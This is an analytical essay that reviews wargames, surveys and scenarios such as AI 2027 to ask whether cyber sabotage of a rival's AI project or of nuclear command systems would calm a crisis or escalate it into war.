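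This disagreement would look different after an attack on an AI project. People notice when an attack cuts off their heating, but a company could keep a ruined training run secret for months. Its government could then retaliate secretly, or not at all, without having to reassure anyone. If the government exposes the attacker, it gives up that freedom, because voters will want to know what it intends to do. Exposure might therefore make a severe response harder to avoid, even though it looks like one of the milder options.

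Players were most willing to use force against Iran. They wanted military strikes, and some discussed overthrowing the government. They used the word "kinetic", military jargon for physical force, 20 times in the Iran game, 6 times in the China game and twice in the Russia game. They considered much smaller steps against Russia, such as sending a carrier group to the region or attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa.

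The games can't show which factor contributed most to these differences, because the Iranian attack killed the most people, had the clearest culprit and came from the weakest opponent. Harding and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the death toll and the players' confidence that the United States would win. They acknowledge that three games are too few and propose 30 to 40 more that would vary each factor separately.

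Chinese sabotage of an AI project would most resemble the Russia game, with few or no deaths, doubtful attribution and a nuclear-armed opponent, which suggests a restrained response. Six of the ten players in that game said that the United States was at war, but their group preferred limited measures. People can evidently call something a war without wanting to respond with armed force, so counting the players who say "war" would overstate how often governments would treat a cyber attack as an act of war.

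The setting also mattered. In the China game, most players considered the quarantine of Taiwan, the disruption of military communications and the poisoned water together enough for war, but they did not seem to regard any one of these as enough by itself. A government might likewise tolerate the sabotage of a training run in a quiet year but, during a crisis over Taiwan, treat the same act as the start of a war.

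Harding and colleagues were surprised that players did not ask what the attacker had intended. When asked, most players in all three games said that intent did not matter. A saboteur who wants only a short delay but burns out a hall full of chips by mistake may therefore face the same response as one who did it deliberately. In Robot Insurgency, however, participants wanted to know whether an attack by an AI agent was deliberate or an accident. Perhaps people care more about intent when they are unsure whether the attack was intended at all.

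Timing was another difficulty. Players wanted to act forcefully while they waited for proof of who was responsible, but those playing cyber officials had to explain that they couldn't retaliate on demand. In the Russia game, they estimated that preparing a cyber counterattack would take weeks. This delay could slow escalation in an ordinary crisis, but in an AI race it might push leaders to escalate. Predd and colleagues found that participants' advice in Two Moonshots depended on how much time they thought they had. A leader who expects the race to end within a month may not wait several weeks for a cyber option when missiles are ready.

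### Retaliation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a written scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes the case that these exercises leave out, in which a government answers an attack on its leading AI project by attacking the rival's project. The American president responds this way after Agent-2's weights are stolen from the fictional company OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but the episode is their best guess at a plausible course of events, not a record of what players usually did.

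The attackers in the story consider the victim's response before they act. Chinese intelligence expects OpenBrain to detect the theft and tighten its security, so China may get only one chance. It passes up the model available in 2026 and waits for a better one, at the risk that it won't be able to steal one later. When the theft comes, about 25 servers each leak roughly 4% of the model, and the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic notices the unusual transfer.

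The American government then adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. Players in Intelligence Rising pooled their cyber power in a similar way, but here the help arrives after the theft. The president's cyber attacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power into a heavily guarded zone with no outside network connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to start using the stolen model.

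If weight theft counts as espionage, the president's order moves the conflict up a rung on the MAIM ladder, from espionage to sabotage. Sabotage can't undo the theft, only delay the thief's use of the weights, and in the story it barely does that. The United States takes on the risks of retaliation, including more tension around Taiwan, for very little benefit.

Retaliating in kind also works badly if the two sides have different amounts to lose. In the Russia game at CSIS, one player argued that blackouts would hurt Russians less than Americans because Russians were used to them. In an AI race, the front-runner has the more valuable project. If the two sides trade sabotage, each may lose three months, but only the front-runner loses part of a lead. The front-runner might prefer to threaten something else the runner-up values, which would extend the conflict beyond AI.

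In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later written scenario, the theft of Agent-2 leads to a different, defensive response. The White House puts military and intelligence staff into the security teams of three leading American AI companies and adds security requirements to their contracts. The companies comply but continue to race one another. The provocation is much the same in both stories, and neither gives a reason to think that one response is more likely than the other.

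### Hardening and the attacker's next move

Hardening can redirect an attacker instead of stopping it, though it seems the safest reply because it threatens nobody. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan that CSIS ran in July 2026 for members of Congress and their staff. Participants had to decide how to respond to AI-backed cyber attacks on the transport and logistics networks that American forces need in order to deploy.

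In the wargame described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI system of the same name played the attacker. *Red Kraken* explains that the system's success depended less on permanent damage than on how much time China could gain while the Americans restored their ports and logistics. A saboteur trying to delay the leader of an AI race also wants to gain time. In the second move, the American team protected the major transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. The AI system adapted by attacking ports again and starting new campaigns against logistics software.

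This was a single exercise, and its targets were far from any AI project, but AI developers have a similar weakness. Even if they guard their own research networks closely, they depend on power companies and cooling equipment suppliers that they don't control. A saboteur who can no longer corrupt a training run quietly may attack a nearby power plant instead. That escalates from covert sabotage to an overt cyber attack on the MAIM ladder, and the victim will find it much harder to ignore.

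## What do wargames and surveys outside AI show about cyber attacks and escalation?

In wargames and surveys about international crises that don't involve AI, people mostly show restraint over cyber attacks. American officials playing wargames rarely launched cyber attacks before the fighting started and did not retaliate for those they suffered. In a survey, Americans were less willing to respond with airstrikes after a cyber attack than after a physical attack that killed as many people. These studies often have larger samples than the AI games, and some assign scenarios at random, so they provide better evidence about causes.

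People who cite this research often merge three claims:

- Leaders choose cyber attacks because they consider them milder than the alternatives.
- Victims reply more mildly to a cyber attack than to a physical attack that does the same damage.
- Cyber attacks calm a crisis, because they let a government respond without using its armed forces.

Each claim could be true without the others. A president might order sabotage because it seems mild, then find that the victim considers it an act of war. Or the victim might not retaliate, and the attacker might take this as permission for a larger attack, so the mild response would make the crisis worse.

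### Officials who held back

Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed six strategic wargames that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016. In these games, 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders could use any instrument of national power to resolve an international crisis. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players varied between games, and the organizers made the cyber weapons more complex as real ones developed.

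The players' behavior changed much less. In *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (2018), Schneider reports that in five of the six games, the officials playing launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to launch a cyber attack. They repeatedly gave fear of escalation as the reason, including the fear that a cyber attack could "lead to nuclear war".

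The American teams were just as restrained when the other side attacked. In every game the adversary launched large cyber attacks. The worst had effects in allied countries that Schneider compares to those of nuclear weapons. No American team retaliated for these attacks. The organizers had told the players who was responsible, so doubts about who attacked cannot explain the restraint. One player's explanation was that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically".

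The players held back because they expected a cyber attack to provoke the adversary, yet cyber attacks did not provoke the players themselves. If foreign leaders react as these Americans did, the players overestimated the danger, and a runner-up in an AI race could conclude that sabotage is safer than it looks. That is a big assumption, though, since everyone who showed this restraint was American.

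Schneider suggests three possible explanations for American restraint. The United States may have held back because it depends heavily on computers and has economic and military power to use instead. American officials may also have come to treat cyber weapons like nuclear ones, partly as a legacy of Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces. Or an attack through a computer may not trigger the gut reaction that a bomb does. Only the third explanation gives much reason to expect the same restraint from China.

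Some evidence suggests that the type of government affects how often players escalate to cyber measures. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), a Monkey Cage article about other crisis games, reported that authoritarian governments did so 35% of the time, compared with 18% for democracies. Overall, these players also tended to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones, so the restraint was not unique to the Naval War College games.

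The exception among the six Naval War College games was due to the leader of the American team, who followed a strategy that Schneider calls "escalate to dominate". It began with early cyber attacks on domestic and military targets and continued with a large conventional offensive. Six games are too few to estimate how often this happens, but this one shows that a leader inclined to take risks can override the caution that prevailed in the others.

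It also shows the leader using a cyber attack to open a war rather than to avoid one. A government that finds an intruder in the network of its leading AI project may not be able to tell which the intruder intends. If it believes that missiles will follow, it has a reason to act before they are launched.

Recent wars suggest another reason for using conventional weapons first, which is that an earlier cyber attack can warn the enemy. Small Wars Journal (2026) compared the timing of cyber attacks in three of these wars. Russia launched cyber attacks before its ground invasion of Ukraine, as it had before invading Georgia in 2008, and the attacks on Ukraine gave early warning of the invasion. Hamas held its cyber attacks until 12 minutes after its assault on Israel began in October 2023. Israel appears to have waited nearly a week after starting its airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 before launching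 any major cyber attack.

Hamas and Israel had already decided on war, so fear of escalation probably doesn't explain the delay. They may have wanted to avoid giving a warning. The order of attacks alone is therefore weak evidence of motives, and the Naval War College results are informative mainly because the players explained their choices. A saboteur in an AI race, by contrast, would have to attack before the training run ends, whether or not fighting has begun.

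### A way out of the crisis?

Much of the argument that cyber operations calm a crisis comes from Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano. They point to June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. In the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), they call such operations "offramps" because a government can use them to harm its rival and show that it is serious without using armed force.

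Jensen and Valeriano tested the idea with a survey about a fictional crisis. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019. Respondents recommended what one country, Green, should do in a crisis with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons and similar military strength. The researchers also gave them a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises to make escalation more likely.

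Two features of the scenario varied at random. In half the versions, a cyber incident helped trigger the crisis, and in half, the list of possible responses included cyber options. About 250 people in each country received each of the four resulting versions.

Respondents said whether Green should de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate. Only 5.5% of Israelis, 9.9% of Americans and 15.8% of Russians chose escalation. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory and offer a valuable offramp. The combined figures for the three countries support the first conclusion better than the second.

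| What Green should do | Cyber options available (1,495 people) | No cyber options (1,498 people) |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 45.4% |
| Respond proportionally | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| Escalate | 10.4% | 10.3% |

The cyber options and the cyber incident each made almost no difference. When there was a cyber incident, 10.5% of respondents wanted to escalate, compared with 10.3% when there wasn't. Jensen and Valeriano point out that 53.4% of the Russians preferred to de-escalate when they had cyber options, compared with 48.6% when they didn't. But among the Israelis, 45.2% preferred to de-escalate with cyber options and 49.0% without them. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance in groups of 500.

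Cyber options did change which measures people selected. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they had them. Jensen and Valeriano see this as a sign that cyber operations can substitute for force.

But a longer list draws people away from every option already on it. Across the three countries, choices of a show of force fell from 243 to 158 (35%) when cyber options were available, and choices of sanctions against individuals fell from 245 to 155 (37%). Cyber options therefore displaced sanctions about as much as they displaced shows of force, and hacking a rival instead of sanctioning individuals does not obviously calm a crisis.

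The "cyber options" were also mostly unlike sabotage. People who wanted to de-escalate could call for limits on offensive cyber operations, warn of the risks, protect networks or ask social media companies to remove propaganda, none of which is an attack. Of the 651 people who wanted a proportional response and had cyber options, 363 chose to strengthen Green's own defenses and only 54 chose to deface a website. The options for escalating included an attack on nuclear command systems, which 24 Russians selected. A finding about "cyber options" in general could therefore reflect support for defensive measures, and is very weak evidence about sabotaging a rival's training run.

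*How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) later provided stronger evidence from experimental wargames about military disputes between equally powerful rivals. The experiment again randomized whether the trigger involved a cyber operation and whether players could respond with one. This time the response options did make a difference. Players with cyber options behaved less aggressively, and players without them took more conventional, escalatory actions, whatever had triggered the crisis.

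Jensen and colleagues explain this as substitution, in which a player who feels a need to respond uses a cyber operation instead of something harsher. Because they assigned the options at random, their result is the best evidence that cyber capabilities can make a crisis somewhat less tense.

But replacing another action with a cyber attack only helps if the other action would have been worse. Suppose that ten governments face a crisis, and that without cyber weapons four would use force and six would negotiate. If cyber weapons lead two of the four to hack instead, fewer governments use force. If they also lead three of the six to hack instead of negotiating, the number of hostile governments rises from four to seven. Whether saboteurs would otherwise have used force or negotiated matters a great deal in an AI race, because many players in the Intelligence Rising games negotiated near the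 end.

Cyber attacks can also accompany force instead of replacing it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, ask whether cyber operations substitute for other means. The Naval War College games suggest that they often do not, since most players had already used conventional weapons when they turned to cyber attack. This result may differ from Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt's because the Naval War College crises escalated into armed conflict, after which players no longer needed a substitute for force.

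### The same damage by different means

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider ran a survey experiment with almost 1,100 US citizens, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared attacks that did the same damage by different means, because people might respond mildly to a cyber attack just because it did little damage.

Each respondent read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. Some read about a cyber attack, others about an airstrike or a nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider also varied the consequences, such as the financial cost and the number of casualties. In a summary of the experiment for Good Authority, they give the support for retaliation by airstrike when the attack had killed thousands of Americans:

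- after a cyber attack, 42%
- after a conventional attack, 55%
- after a nuclear attack, 62%

The difference between the cyber and the conventional attack is 13 percentage points, although both killed thousands. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, the full study Kreps and Schneider published in 2019, supports ranking hostile acts by their means, because respondents seem to have judged attacks partly that way.

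Still, 42% is a large minority, and a president who wanted to bomb the attacker would have that support before trying to persuade the public. The survey respondents answered alone and bore no responsibility for the outcome, whereas the officials in the Naval War College games argued with colleagues and had to consider the adversary's next move. Both groups reacted less strongly to cyber attacks, and because the groups were so different, the finding is more credible than either result alone.

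Nobody is sure why people react this way. Kreps and Schneider suggest that Americans may find it hard to imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands. Culprits are harder to identify, deaths from a failed power grid or water supply come days later, and there are no frightening explosions. But *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research in which people had similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. It suggests instead that people react more mildly to cyber attacks because they tend to be covert. If so, a saboteur who openly shuts down a data center's cooling could not count on a milder response.

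Self-interest may also explain why people hold back. The Washington Post described a survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyber attack that did as much damage as an airstrike. Often they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long exchange because it depends more on the internet. People who reason this way are worried about losing, not convinced that the attack was mild, and they might favor a forceful reply if they thought their side could win.

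In the Tantalus wargame, threats were as likely to deter players from a cyber attack as from a conventional one, according to War on the Rocks.

### When the damage gets worse

Restraint also weakens as the harm increases. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge descriptions made from randomly combined features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The American public generally supported answering a cyber attack with a cyber attack.

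Survey respondents chose harsher retaliation as the damage from a cyber attack grew, and the harshest when many people died. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), an account of the research, they thought billions of dollars of economic damage justified the same retaliation as several deaths. The type of target (business, hospital or military) and the attacker's stated reason mattered less.

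This suggests that sabotaging an AI project could be risky even if nobody dies. The loss of a training run worth a few hundred million dollars might not make people want more than a response in kind, but the destruction of a hall full of chips might, especially if the public also counted the value of a lost lead. And if it matters little that the target is a business, a saboteur gains little by attacking a private company instead of a government laboratory.

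*Thresholds in Cyberspace* (2020), a set of slides by Schneider, places cyber operations with purely virtual effects near the bottom of Schneider's escalation ladder, next to sanctions, diplomacy and spying. Operations with violent, strategic or overt effects have no settled place on it. Secretly corrupting a training run looks like a virtual effect, but the effect is also strategic if the run would have given its owner a decisive lead. The low ranking of cyber attacks therefore applies least clearly to sabotage of such a run, which is the most important case for AI.

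Officials, too, may become less patient when people at home die. Players wanted to retaliate in the deadly scenarios that Harding and colleagues ran at CSIS, unlike the American teams at the Naval War College. American officials may also have become more willing to retaliate since 2016, but the two sets of games differ in too many ways to tell.

The main studies support different claims, and none supports all three.

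| Study | Do people choose cyber attack as the milder option? | Do victims reply more mildly? | Does it calm a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Naval War College games (Schneider) | No. Players feared escalation and usually attacked with conventional weapons first | Yes. No American team retaliated | No test |
| Survey in three countries (Jensen and Valeriano) | Unclear. Many of the cyber options were not attacks | No difference between crises with and without a cyber incident, but no comparison of equal damage | No effect on the wish to escalate |
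| Experimental wargames (Jensen and colleagues) | Yes. Players used cyber operations in place of harsher ones | No sign of it among players without cyber options | Partly. Players with cyber options escalated less |
| Survey experiment (Kreps and Schneider, in Good Authority) | No test | Yes, with equal damage | No test |
| Conjoint experiment (Leal and Musgrave) | No test | Mostly in kind, but harsher as deaths and costs rise | No test |

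### Did anyone test whether cyber attacks calm a crisis?

In *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (2021), Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, points out that no two nuclear powers of similar strength had ever used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis. Policymakers could rely only on research, and he thought the research gave them no grounds for confidence. The Atlantic Council, which had published Jensen and Valeriano's survey, also published a version of his critique, *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (2022).

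His main objection is to the order of the questions. Participants first said whether they wanted to de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate. They then saw a list of measures that the researchers had already sorted into those three categories. When a participant who wanted to de-escalate picked a cyber option from the de-escalatory list, this showed that the participant liked the option, but not that it would calm the other side. Valeriano and Jensen had acknowledged that how an opponent would perceive such moves was an open question.

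The objection is convincing, and it helps explain why the two survey groups gave almost identical answers. People who had not yet seen any cyber options could hardly have changed their minds because of them. The higher figure for Russians with cyber options was therefore probably noise.

Fischerkeller also objects to drawing conclusions about crises from ordinary disputes. Jensen and Valeriano relied partly on a record of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Those incidents did not tend to lead to crisis or war. Researchers commonly define a crisis as a situation in which a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, have limited time to respond and think fighting has become more likely. Under a definition like this, only 23% of military disputes in one widely used dataset included a crisis. According to Fischerkeller, none of the cyber disputes did.

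A government that believes its rival is months from a decisive lead in AI would see a threat to its basic values and have little time to act. The record of cyber incidents includes few governments in that position, so years of hacking without war may be poor evidence about the last months of an AI race.

Fischerkeller argues that the other wargames Jensen and Valeriano cited don't support an offramp either. In eight games by Benjamin Jensen and David Banks about a crisis between the United States and China, players chose from cards with cyber, military and diplomatic actions, and an umpire rolled a die to decide which succeeded. Both sides were less aggressive than expected, but the design could not show why. In the Naval War College games, players thought cyber attacks would escalate the crisis, which is close to the opposite of an offramp.

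Fischerkeller's reasons for expecting escalation are theoretical. States have few shared rules about cyber attacks in a crisis, so one side may cross a line it didn't know about. The effects can also spread further than the attacker intended. For example, an attack on the power supply of one data center could cause blackouts across a region if the local grid is connected to a larger one. The rival would then have to judge whether the attacker intended the wider blackout.

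Fischerkeller also disputes the idea that reversible damage makes an operation safer, and calls reversibility in a crisis "a vice rather than a virtue". His argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A government that uses an attack it can undo keeps a way out for itself. The opponent may take this as a lack of will and push harder.

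This argument applies better to attacks meant to send a message than to sabotage. Someone who secretly corrupts a training run isn't trying to show resolve and would prefer that the victim not notice. The argument does apply to a warning attack, such as briefly shutting down a data center's cooling to show what the attacker could do. A leader who takes the short shutdown as a sign of timidity might speed up the project instead of stopping it.

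The later experiment by Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt answers about half of the critique. They compared what players did with and without cyber options, rather than relying only on an attitude players stated beforehand, and found that the options reduced escalation. This is experimental evidence for a calming effect. The experiment doesn't settle Fischerkeller's question about the opponent, because a player can choose a cyber operation as the less escalatory response and still enrage the other side.

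The experiment offers only a hint about that. Some of its players faced a crisis that began with a rival's cyber operation, and those without cyber options of their own turned to conventional escalation just as players in other crises did. To learn more, researchers would need two live teams. They could give one team cyber options in a random half of the games and record what the other team does over the next few rounds. Fewer military strikes by either side in those games would mean that cyber attacks had calmed the crises.

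Recruiting enough people is feasible. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame about cyber and nuclear weapons with 580 players. That would be enough for 72 games with two teams of four players each.

Such an experiment should also vary the stakes. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) describes whether cyber capabilities are escalatory as one of the most debated questions in the field. That may be partly because the question has no single answer. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that the effect depends on geopolitical conditions. Under some conditions a cyber operation releases pressure, and under others it sparks a larger conflict. An experiment that uses only a territorial dispute between equals can detect the first effect and miss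 the second.

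## What happens when a cyber attack threatens something a state cannot afford to lose?

People mostly stay calm about cyber attacks in ordinary crises, but those crises rarely threaten a state's survival. The closest test of a crisis that does is a wargame about hacking nuclear command systems. Players who knew that a rival could disable their nuclear weapons did not rush to use them first. Instead, players who thought they could disable the rival's weapons took larger risks.

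### Why nuclear command is the closest case

A nuclear power depends on sensors that warn of an attack, leaders who decide how to respond, and communication links that carry their orders to missiles, bombers and submarines. A cyber attack on this command system resembles the sabotage of a leading AI project because both have a vital target. In both cases, the victim may not know about the intruder, and the intruder can't be sure of keeping its access. Waiting is also dangerous in both, since a government that hesitates may lose the ability to respond.

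In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain why a hidden weakness in a nuclear command network makes a crisis more dangerous. States can show off their nuclear weapons, because knowing about a missile does little to help an enemy stop it. But if a state reveals a way into its rival's network, the rival will soon close it.

Suppose country A can secretly block country B's launch orders. B believes its missiles work and threatens to use them unless A backs down. A knows B can't carry out the threat and refuses. Each side expects the other to give way, so they may fight a war they would have avoided if B had known A could block the launch.

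The attacker is also under time pressure. Gartzke and Lindsay describe CANOPY WING, a secret American Cold War program known from documents an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders. The Soviet Union would eventually have restored its networks, so the United States would have had one chance to attack and a strong incentive to use everything it had.

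However, Gartzke and Lindsay also think a government that discovers the intrusion may compromise, because it learns that it is weaker than it thought.

### One crisis, four versions

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider and colleagues used a wargame to test how people behave in such a crisis. They ran it between May 2018 and May 2020 at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and online. Of the 580 players, 71% were American and 56% had at least 15 years of professional experience. About 16% considered themselves nuclear experts.

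Teams of four to six players each acted as the cabinet of a fictional country called Our State. Its neighbor, Other State, had similar military strength, and both had nuclear weapons they could launch from land, sea and air. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

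Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, a way to break into a computer system, that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Teams in the second had an intelligence report that Other State had the same kind of exploit against Our State. Teams in the third had both, and a control group had neither.

The descriptions of the exploit and the weakness were almost identical. Each attack was highly likely to succeed and would last for an unknown time, and the victim might eventually trace it. Teams with the exploit didn't know how long they would keep their access, and teams with the weakness didn't know how to fix it.

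Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. If it had not changed what players did, the researchers could have concluded that weaker exploits would not either. But any effect they found might be smaller in a real crisis.

Each team wrote a plan and chose its actions from a list of 16, ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack. The players then answered individual surveys about their reasons. The teams had no live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second. This made the teams easy to compare, but it also meant no team suffered a cyber attack. The game therefore shows how people behave when they know about a weakness, but it doesn't show how they retaliate after someone exploits it.

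### What the teams planned

In the first scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions while mobilizing troops and strengthening their defenses. A third put their nuclear forces on alert, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 85% planned air attacks and 81% put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9% planned a nuclear attack.

| What the team had | Teams in first and second scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyber attack on nuclear command, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
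|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and weakness | 30 and 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27 and 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weakness only | 30 and 23 | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28 and 24 | 28% | Just over 30% of all teams without an exploit | 0% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to about eight teams, all of which had an exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, this result would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. The other differences are less convincing, since the gap in nuclear alerts in the first scenario and the gap in nuclear attacks between teams with only an exploit and teams with both could easily be due to chance.

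### Fear, caution and confidence

Schneider and colleagues compared three hypotheses:

- Fear: a government that doubts its ability to retaliate will use nuclear weapons before it loses them, or loosen its control over them.
- Caution: uncertainty about cyber attacks makes governments hold back.
- Confidence: a government that trusts its own exploit will act more aggressively.

The results give no sign that fear drove teams to use nuclear weapons first. If it had, the teams with only a weakness should have been the quickest to attack. None of those 23 teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, and they were the least likely of the four groups to put nuclear forces on alert. No team cited fear about its own weakness in its plan as a reason for a nuclear attack. With only 23 teams, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%, which would be alarming for nuclear first use.

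The evidence for caution comes mainly from what players said. On the teams with only a weakness, about 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the weakness made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Neither these teams nor the control teams used nuclear weapons, so their behavior does not confirm this.

Some of these players also held back for reasons that had little to do with prudence. One said, "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". A player who doubts that the weapons will work may show much less restraint once they are fixed.

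Having a weakness also did little to stop teams from launching cyber attacks in a severe crisis. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that also had a weakness. Fear of a similar attack in return probably deterred some of them. By the second scenario, 92% of the teams with both an exploit and a weakness attacked Other State's nuclear command, some because they assumed that Other State had already compromised theirs.

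The confidence hypothesis had the most support. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about attacking Other State's ability to use its nuclear weapons. Twenty planned to use a cyber exploit, another 19 planned to combine one with other military attacks, and four planned to attack without one. One team intended to cut off Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

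Many players said they used the exploit because it was a "less escalatory option", and they often hoped it would stay secret. These are the usual reasons for ranking cyber attack below armed force, but here many teams used the exploit to make a much more severe act possible.

Cyber operations in general had little influence on how violent the crises became, according to Schneider and colleagues in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, which uses the same series of games. Teams used them mostly to shape the public story before a war and to support their armed forces during it. The exploit against nuclear command was probably different because it offered a way to remove the rival's strongest weapon.

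### Where the greater danger lies

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the greater danger is overconfidence in one's own exploit. Players tended to treat the exploit as reliable and the weakness as manageable, although the descriptions of both were equally uncertain. Many of the teams with a weakness planned to fix it or work around it, even though the organizers had told them it was unclear how to do so.

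Some of this may not have been overconfidence. The organizers had told the teams that the exploit would probably work, so a team that relied on it was believing its briefing. The teams that had no exploit but still planned to attack Other State's nuclear command are better evidence of overconfidence. They had no information about whether such an attack was possible, and some built their whole plan around it.

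Fear of a weakness led many of the affected teams to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to make the launch automatic, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that plan, a hacker could have triggered a nuclear war without anyone in the government deciding to start one. The fear hypothesis predicted this loosening of control, so the game refutes only its prediction that teams would rush to attack.

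In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast interview, Schneider says that uncertainty about cyber attacks made players anxious and slow. This baffled Schneider, who had expected uncertainty to be the main path to war. Schneider has become increasingly convinced that certainty about a rival's weaknesses is more dangerous than uncertainty.

### How an AI project differs

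Nobody has tested whether these results apply to AI projects, so the comparison is an inference. A runner-up with access to the leader's network is like a team with an exploit, and a leader that knows about the intruder is like a team with a weakness.

The two states in the game were equally strong, whereas an AI race has a leader and a runner-up. Schneider and colleagues asked players what they would have done against a stronger rival and against a weaker one. At least 40% said they would have used cyber operations more in each case, which suggests that a difference in strength makes sabotage more likely.

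A country that loses control of its nuclear weapons may face destruction or blackmail the same day, whereas one that loses an AI training run keeps its armed forces and existing AI models but loses an advantage it expected to gain. The second country should therefore be less desperate and less likely to respond violently, unless its leaders already think their safety depends on the project.

Leaders who suspect a nuclear strike may have only minutes to decide how to respond. A ruined AI training run sets a project back by weeks or months, so the victim has time to investigate, which favors restraint.

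However, the saboteur has to act before the training run ends, and may not know when that will be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that rivals might get little warning if a developer needs only a small amount of extra training on an existing model. A runner-up that fears missing its chance has a reason to attack early.

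The damage from a cyber attack can be temporary, whether the target is a nuclear launch system or an AI project. Blocking launch orders for a few hours achieves little by itself, so the attacker has a strong reason to follow up with bombs or missiles before the victim recovers. An AI saboteur wants delay, which a cyber attack can provide without an air strike. This makes it easier to stay below the threshold of war, at least the first time.

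Staying short of war may get harder if the leader repairs the damage and carries on. The runner-up would have to attack again, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether repeated sabotage is viable. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet took years to develop, but that within weeks of its discovery defenders had patched the flaws it used. If the runner-up has run out of ways into the network and still fears the project, it might turn to missiles.

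The most important difference between AI sabotage and the attack in the game is probably the victim's ability to retaliate. Sabotaging a training run does not disable any missiles, so the victim doesn't have to strike back immediately or lose the chance, which should reduce panic. But the victim also has no reason to doubt that its weapons will work, and that doubt restrained some players in the game. It is hard to say which effect matters more.

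The two cases become more alike if the runner-up thinks the leader's AI could disable its nuclear weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence could overcome cyber defenses and disable an enemy's command systems. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, thinks a country behind in AI could probably protect its nuclear systems well enough to retaliate.

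If the runner-up's leaders believe the more alarming view, they are in the same position as a team with a weakness, even before the AI exists. The game suggests that they would be more likely to loosen control over their nuclear weapons than to use them immediately. Looser control would make every later crisis more dangerous, including those unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that in a standoff over AI sabotage, as in a nuclear one, there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". Giving more people permission to launch increases that danger.

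The saboteur's confidence in the exploit also matters, since confidence did the most to make players aggressive. A real saboteur would have no game organizer to tell it that the attack will probably work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could do enough damage to the other's AI effort without nuclear weapons. If the state in second place accepts this argument, it has less reason to try sabotage, but it may also conclude that only force would be enough.

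Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that attackers are more certain of success against a network with a few large hubs than against one with many small, well-connected parts. An AI developer that trains its best model in a single data center therefore makes an attacker more confident. If the developer has copies of its work and spare chips elsewhere, the attacker is less sure that the damage will last.

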